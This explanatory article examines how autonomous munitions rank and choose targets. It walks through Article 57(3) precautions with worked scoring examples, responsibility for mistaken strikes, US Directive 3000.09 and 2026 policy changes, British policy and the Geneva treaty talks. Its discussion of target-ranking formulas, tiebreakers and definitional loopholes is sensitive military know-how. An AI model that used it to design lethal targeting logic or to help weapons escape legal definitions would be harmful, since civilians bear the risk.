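Suppose a commander wants to open a route for helicopters that will collect wounded soldiers, and destroying either of two air-defence launchers would do it. One launcher is parked beside a block of flats and the other beside a wood. A military supply truck is crossing an open field nearby. A munition has all three in view:

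| Target | Threat score | Target value | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher beside the flats | 0.85 | 0.90 | 3 |
| Launcher beside the wood | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Supply truck in the field | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |

A ranking by threat or by value puts the launcher beside the flats first. Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one beside the wood, since destroying either launcher would open the route and attacking that one endangers far fewer people. A commander might judge that three expected deaths would not be excessive for a flight that could save dozens of soldiers. The attack beside the flats would then pass the proportionality test but still break this rule. Attacking the truck would endanger nobody, but the rule doesn't require the attacker to choose it, because destroying it wouldn't open the route.

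Designers could subtract a penalty from a target's value for each expected death. In this example, a penalty of 0.2 per death reduces the launcher beside the flats to 0.30 and the one beside the wood to 0.87, which correctly ranks the launcher beside the wood first. But suppose the launchers had values of 0.90 and 0.80, with 0.3 and 0.1 expected deaths. The same penalty would rank the attack with more expected deaths first, by 0.84 to 0.78, even if the commander considered the two advantages similar.

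A two-step method would be closer to the rule. The software would first group the targets that offer a similar advantage, then choose the one in that group that endangers civilians least. Somebody would still have to decide how close two values must be to count as similar, and that depends on the purpose of the mission. If the helicopters were due to fly past the flats but not the wood, only the first launcher would matter, even if both were the same model and had the same preset value.

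Two launchers of the same type would tie on a simple priority list. The software would then need a tiebreaker, such as which launcher is closer or which appears more clearly on the sensor. If the designers hadn't considered Article 57(3), that minor setting could send the munition to the launcher near the flats.

Many munitions may attack the first object that matches a profile, without comparing it with others. Sari thinks Article 57(3) may apply when a weapon is programmed to choose between several possible targets, and that people can't fully carry out the duty before the weapon has found those targets. The rule applies when a choice is possible, and a commander who could have had the munition look around for another minute arguably had a choice. The commander can also reduce the problem before launch by sending the munition to the wood instead of the flats. Armies may still have an incentive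 to buy weapons that never compare targets, because these might seem to escape the rule.

### Who answers for an unlawful choice?

Responsibility is simplest to assign to the state. Under the protocol, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do in a war, and it may have to pay compensation for violations. Because a soldier launched the munition, the state can't avoid responsibility by saying that the software picked the target.

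The duty to verify falls on individuals who "plan or decide upon" the attack. The British manual applies this to people ranging from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The test is whether the person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out. A planner who sets the area and priorities plainly does, and so does an operator who can abort. An engineer who wrote the scoring formula two years earlier probably doesn't plan or decide on any particular attack, although the formula may have determined which vehicle the munition struck.

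A mistaken attack is not necessarily unlawful, because the drafters of the protocol rejected a duty to guarantee that every target is military and instead required what is feasible. Sari explains that the appeal judges in the *Karadžić* case asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was making an effective contribution to military action. If a munition strikes a tractor, investigators would therefore need to find out what the commander knew about the software's error rate, the traffic and how long it had been since anyone looked at the road. Conversely, a commander who verified nothing and happened to hit a tank may have broken the rule on precautions even though no civilian was harmed.

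Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. In *Ntaganda*, the International Criminal Court described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". A defence lawyer could argue that a commander who intended to destroy launchers never selected the tractor, and so did not direct an attack against it. That argument would be weaker if the commander knew that the software flagged about as many civilian vehicles as military ones and launched the munition over a busy road anyway. On the ICRC's account, such a launch would itself be an indiscriminate attack, so the commander would breach the law by activating the weapon there, whichever vehicle it later hit.

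Proving any of this would require records of what the commander was told, which version of the software was running and what the munition's sensors detected. But they might show that the tests were sound, the planner excluded populated areas and the software failed in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. If everyone did what was feasible, the attack may not have broken any of these rules, and the farmer's family would have no clear claim against the commander or the state.

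## What rules do governments apply?

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so governments write much of the detail into rules for their own forces. The American rules, among the most detailed that any government has published, are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive binds the department's staff and forces, but the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

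### When ranking counts as selecting

The directive defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, as one that can select and attack targets by itself once activated. A weapon that an operator watches and can override is still autonomous under this definition, and the directive calls it "operator-supervised".

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Its software may still find, track and point out objects, time the shot and steer the weapon. The permitted functions also include "prioritizing selected targets", so software can rank targets without making the weapon autonomous, as long as an operator has already selected all of them.

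The answer then depends on how much an operator can select at once. A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class of targets or a type such as one model of tank. An officer who picks out four tanks crossing a ford has selected a group, but one who programs a munition to attack any tank of that model has not, even if the munition later finds the same four.

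A drone that searches a road with a preset list (launchers, then tanks, then trucks) is autonomous under the directive because the software selects the vehicle, even though people ranked the categories. The drone at Karlskoga would also be autonomous if it worked as Scaleout describes.

The clause on prioritising fits a loitering munition less well than a weapon that will attack all the selected targets in turn. Suppose an operator marks the tank, the launcher and the bridge-layer on a screen, and the munition attacks whichever its software ranks first. Because it has only one warhead, the ranking determines which crew is attacked. The munition still counts as semi-autonomous, because a person selected all three vehicles. That classification is reasonable if the concern is that the weapon might attack a tractor, but it is less reassuring if attacking one of the three vehicles would endanger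 many more civilians than attacking another.

Some "fire and forget" munitions, including ones that lock on to a target after launch, also count as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker will find only targets an operator selected. A missile that arrives two minutes after someone spotted a column of tanks could meet this condition, but a munition that circles for two hours probably couldn't, because other vehicles may drive into view. The directive sets no time limit, so someone has to decide when a munition no longer counts as semi-autonomous.

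Because the definition also includes the word "intended", two identical aircraft could fall into different categories if their users had different plans for them. The directive limits this problem by treating a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous for review. But if the only difference between the modes is a software setting, as Bode and Watts suspect of many loitering munitions, an army could field the weapon as semi-autonomous and change the setting later. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls for an update to the definitions and describes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

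### Who has to approve such a weapon

The United States requires senior approval for most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Each time, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, have to agree.

The reviewers check that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more input from an operator. They also check whether the design and planned use, including the "target selection and engagement logic", account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. This review is the closest the Department of Defense comes to requiring a check on a ranking formula. The department sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require anyone to compare the software's order with the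 one officers would choose.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle are also exempt, provided the systems target equipment and not people. The Phalanx, which shoots down missiles, is one example. Supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels are exempt too. None of these exemptions covers a loitering munition that hunts launchers over enemy territory, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

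An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Scaleout's chief executive hopes to issue several versions of the company's software in a day, which would be impossible if three senior officials had to sign off each one. But reviewers also have to confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Many changes would fall between a small correction to the recognition software, which could presumably go ahead after testing, and the addition of trucks to a target list that contained only tanks, which seems more likely to need a new review.

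None of this applies to software that isn't part of a weapon system. A program that ranks vehicles on a soldier's tablet therefore seems not to need the review, even if the same code would need it inside a munition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close that gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

### How much judgement is "appropriate"?

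Under the directive, people who command or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require anyone to see a target or approve an individual attack.

Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft-identification experiments, was running the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the current version came out. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

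Flexible wording lets the same rule cover a ship's crew with a missile seconds away and an operator who has been watching a parked launcher for half an hour, but it also means outsiders can rarely show that the Pentagon has broken the rule. A commander who sends a munition into an empty valley for 20 minutes has probably exercised an appropriate level of judgement, but the text doesn't make clear whether the same is true of one who sends it over a village for two hours.

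Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a stronger standard because it requires real control over each use of force. People can still disagree about whether a preset order of target priority gives an operator real control over an attack two hours later.

### What changed in Washington in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg's reporters read it, and The Straits Times carried their account in *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as human-in-the-loop, with a person initiating actions, and forecasts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", known as human-on-the-loop. It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely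 autonomous systems".

These passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they are closer to a forecast than to permission. The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and an appendix states that automation doesn't replace human thinking. It also makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, whatever automated tools they use. If a munition followed a preset list, the commander would be responsible for the order of that list. The doctrine says AI-enhanced decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply any.

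Two months later, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, which also calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum requires rigorous testing, and AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

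The memorandum omits the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. Its nearest equivalent is controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A loitering munition could meet this standard without meeting the one on human judgment. For example, staff who reviewed the day's attacks each evening and corrected the priority list might claim to control the system, although nobody had judged any particular target beforehand.

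The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. A supplier would then find it hard to enforce a condition that a person must approve each target. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, an AI company whose tools it has used on classified networks, after the company insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

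The 90 days ran out on 3 September. By early December, the Pentagon appeared to have published no new version, so the 2023 text was still the latest public one. The Pentagon could have updated it without releasing the update, since it did not make the April doctrine public and the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

Some senators tried to influence or limit the rewrite. Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, warning that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied forces. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee had just put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous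 Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require systems to allow commanders and operators "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The phrase would be just as vague in a statute, but the Pentagon could no longer remove it by itself.

Written rules also depend on people to apply them. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of 10 officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The survey covered six "responsible AI" guidelines from a 2021 memo. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines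 had filled three of its ten posts.

The survey doesn't show that anyone broke the directive, because its sample was tiny, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the directive requires a monitoring plan before an autonomous weapon enters service, and monitoring is the most likely way to discover that a loitering munition keeps ranking tractors as if they were launchers.

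### What would Britain be dropping?

In 2026, British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that people always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One British official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Semafor adds that other NATO countries were debating whether to relax similar limits.

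Britain's published policy is not definite about how much human control a weapon needs. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, quotes two Ministry of Defence documents. JSP 936, a rulebook on AI from November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight". *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, a policy statement from 2022, commits the ministry to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", and allows people to exercise that control by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits. A munition with a preset area, time limit and target priorities might comply.

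The requirement under discussion, that people choose each target, may therefore be a practice, an unpublished order or the newspaper's shorthand for these phrases. If it is a practice, Britain could drop it without changing its published policy, and Parliament and other governments might not notice.

The official's remark about adversaries repeats the military argument based on speed and jamming. It is irrelevant to how well the software chooses targets, because a munition that hits a tractor is wasted however unscrupulous the enemy is.

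Iain Overton (2026) raised concerns about human control and civilian casualties in *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence. He also criticised the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. That failure would matter more if software chose the targets, because without records the ministry could not tell whether the change was killing more civilians or fewer.

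### One drone under three definitions

A treaty on autonomous weapons would need a definition of them that many governments could accept. A group of governmental experts in Geneva has been drafting a definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

The chair's draft of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and connected technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without the operator intervening. The ICRC's definition covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention.

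All three definitions include the word "select", but the draft and the ICRC's definition have no equivalent of the American rule about specific target groups. The table applies the three definitions to six ways of using a munition over the same road. The American column follows the directive's text fairly directly, while several entries in the other two columns are interpretations of short definitions.

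| What people do | Directive 3000.09 | June 2026 draft | ICRC's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark one vehicle, which the munition then follows | Semi-autonomous | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mark three vehicles; the software attacks the one it ranks first | Semi-autonomous | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pick out one column; the software chooses a vehicle in it | Semi-autonomous | Probably covered | Probably covered |
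| Rank categories; the software finds and attacks the first vehicle | Autonomous | Depends on the meaning of "select" | Covered |
| Rank categories and watch, able to abort | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Same as the row above | Covered |
| Rank categories and approve the vehicle the software proposes | Semi-autonomous | Not covered, unless only a setting makes it wait | Not covered |

The draft is hardest to apply to the drone in the fourth row, which ranks preset categories. Sari points out that "select" could mean two things. If it covers only finding a particular vehicle, the software does all the selecting and the drone is a lethal autonomous weapon system. If it also covers the earlier choice of categories, people have done part of the selecting. A government that wanted to keep such drones out of a treaty could then argue that they don't select targets "without intervention by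 a human".

That argument would remove nearly every existing weapon from the definition, because people almost always choose the categories. Sari describes the experts as alternating between broader and narrower readings. He thinks they should focus less on the words that connect "identify", "select" and "engage", and more on how people and the system divide the work. This seems sensible for the drone over the road. A text based on who chose the category, who chose the vehicle and who could stop the attack would be clear to apply, because all three are known, whereas people would disagree about whether the drone "selects".

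With "and" joining all three functions, the draft covers only weapons that perform all of them. If an operator marks three vehicles and the software picks one, a government could argue that the draft doesn't apply because a person identified the targets. That argument would fail if "or" joined the first two functions.

The word "can" also has a large effect on which weapons the draft covers. The munition in the last row waits for a person's approval. If it waits only because of a setting that soldiers can switch off, it arguably *can* attack without intervention, and the draft would cover it. Under that reading, the draft would also cover many loitering munitions that their makers advertise as human-in-the-loop.

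### Two more years in Geneva

The convention's members held a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026. Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

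The conference agreed to a weaker mandate. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument "is still open". The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called it a "watered-down mandate".

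Both descriptions are fair. The members have agreed for the first time to draw up an instrument, which goes further than another round of discussion. But they could finish in 2028 with a voluntary code, or with no text at all. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

Activists blamed mainly Russia, but also the United States, for blocking stronger language. AP writes that both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons. Some of the American reasons appear in the 2026 presidential memorandum, which argues that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians, and that competitors are already using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Opponents can also argue that a treaty would be hard to verify, because a munition's software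 could be changed after an inspection.

More governments support a treaty than oppose one. According to the ICRC, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, the month before the conference. Supporters mainly argue that people should make decisions about life and death and that these weapons can behave unpredictably. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, added that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. If before 2028 armies buy many munitions that choose their own targets, they will have more to lose from a ban.

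These governments could also negotiate outside the convention, where no single country would have a veto. States did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out some of the main developers. Such a treaty might still influence what other countries buy, and it would give lawyers an agreed definition of these weapons.

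### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people can't adequately predict. All other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, and would have to be kept away from civilians. The treaty would also limit the duration, area and scale of each use, and require that people can supervise the weapons and switch them off in time. The ICRC has recommended these restrictions since 2021.

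A drone that ranks vehicles would probably fall outside the second prohibition, because its target profiles describe machines, even though an attack on a tank usually kills the crew. The prohibition would cover a drone whose list included "group of soldiers". Whether the first prohibition applies would depend on the software. People can read a fixed list of three vehicle types and foresee how the drone will rank them, although they can't foresee every recognition error. A drone that keeps learning during its mission would be much harder to defend, because nobody approved the version of the software that makes the attack.

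The restrictions would then determine what is allowed in most cases. The drone could hunt tanks and launchers in an empty valley for 20 minutes with an operator watching. Its target list could not include trucks, because trucks are not military by nature, and it could not search a road at the edge of a village while farmers and ambulances were using it. The supervision requirement would cause the most trouble in a war like Ukraine's, because the drone would have to break off its mission whenever jamming cut its link to the operator.
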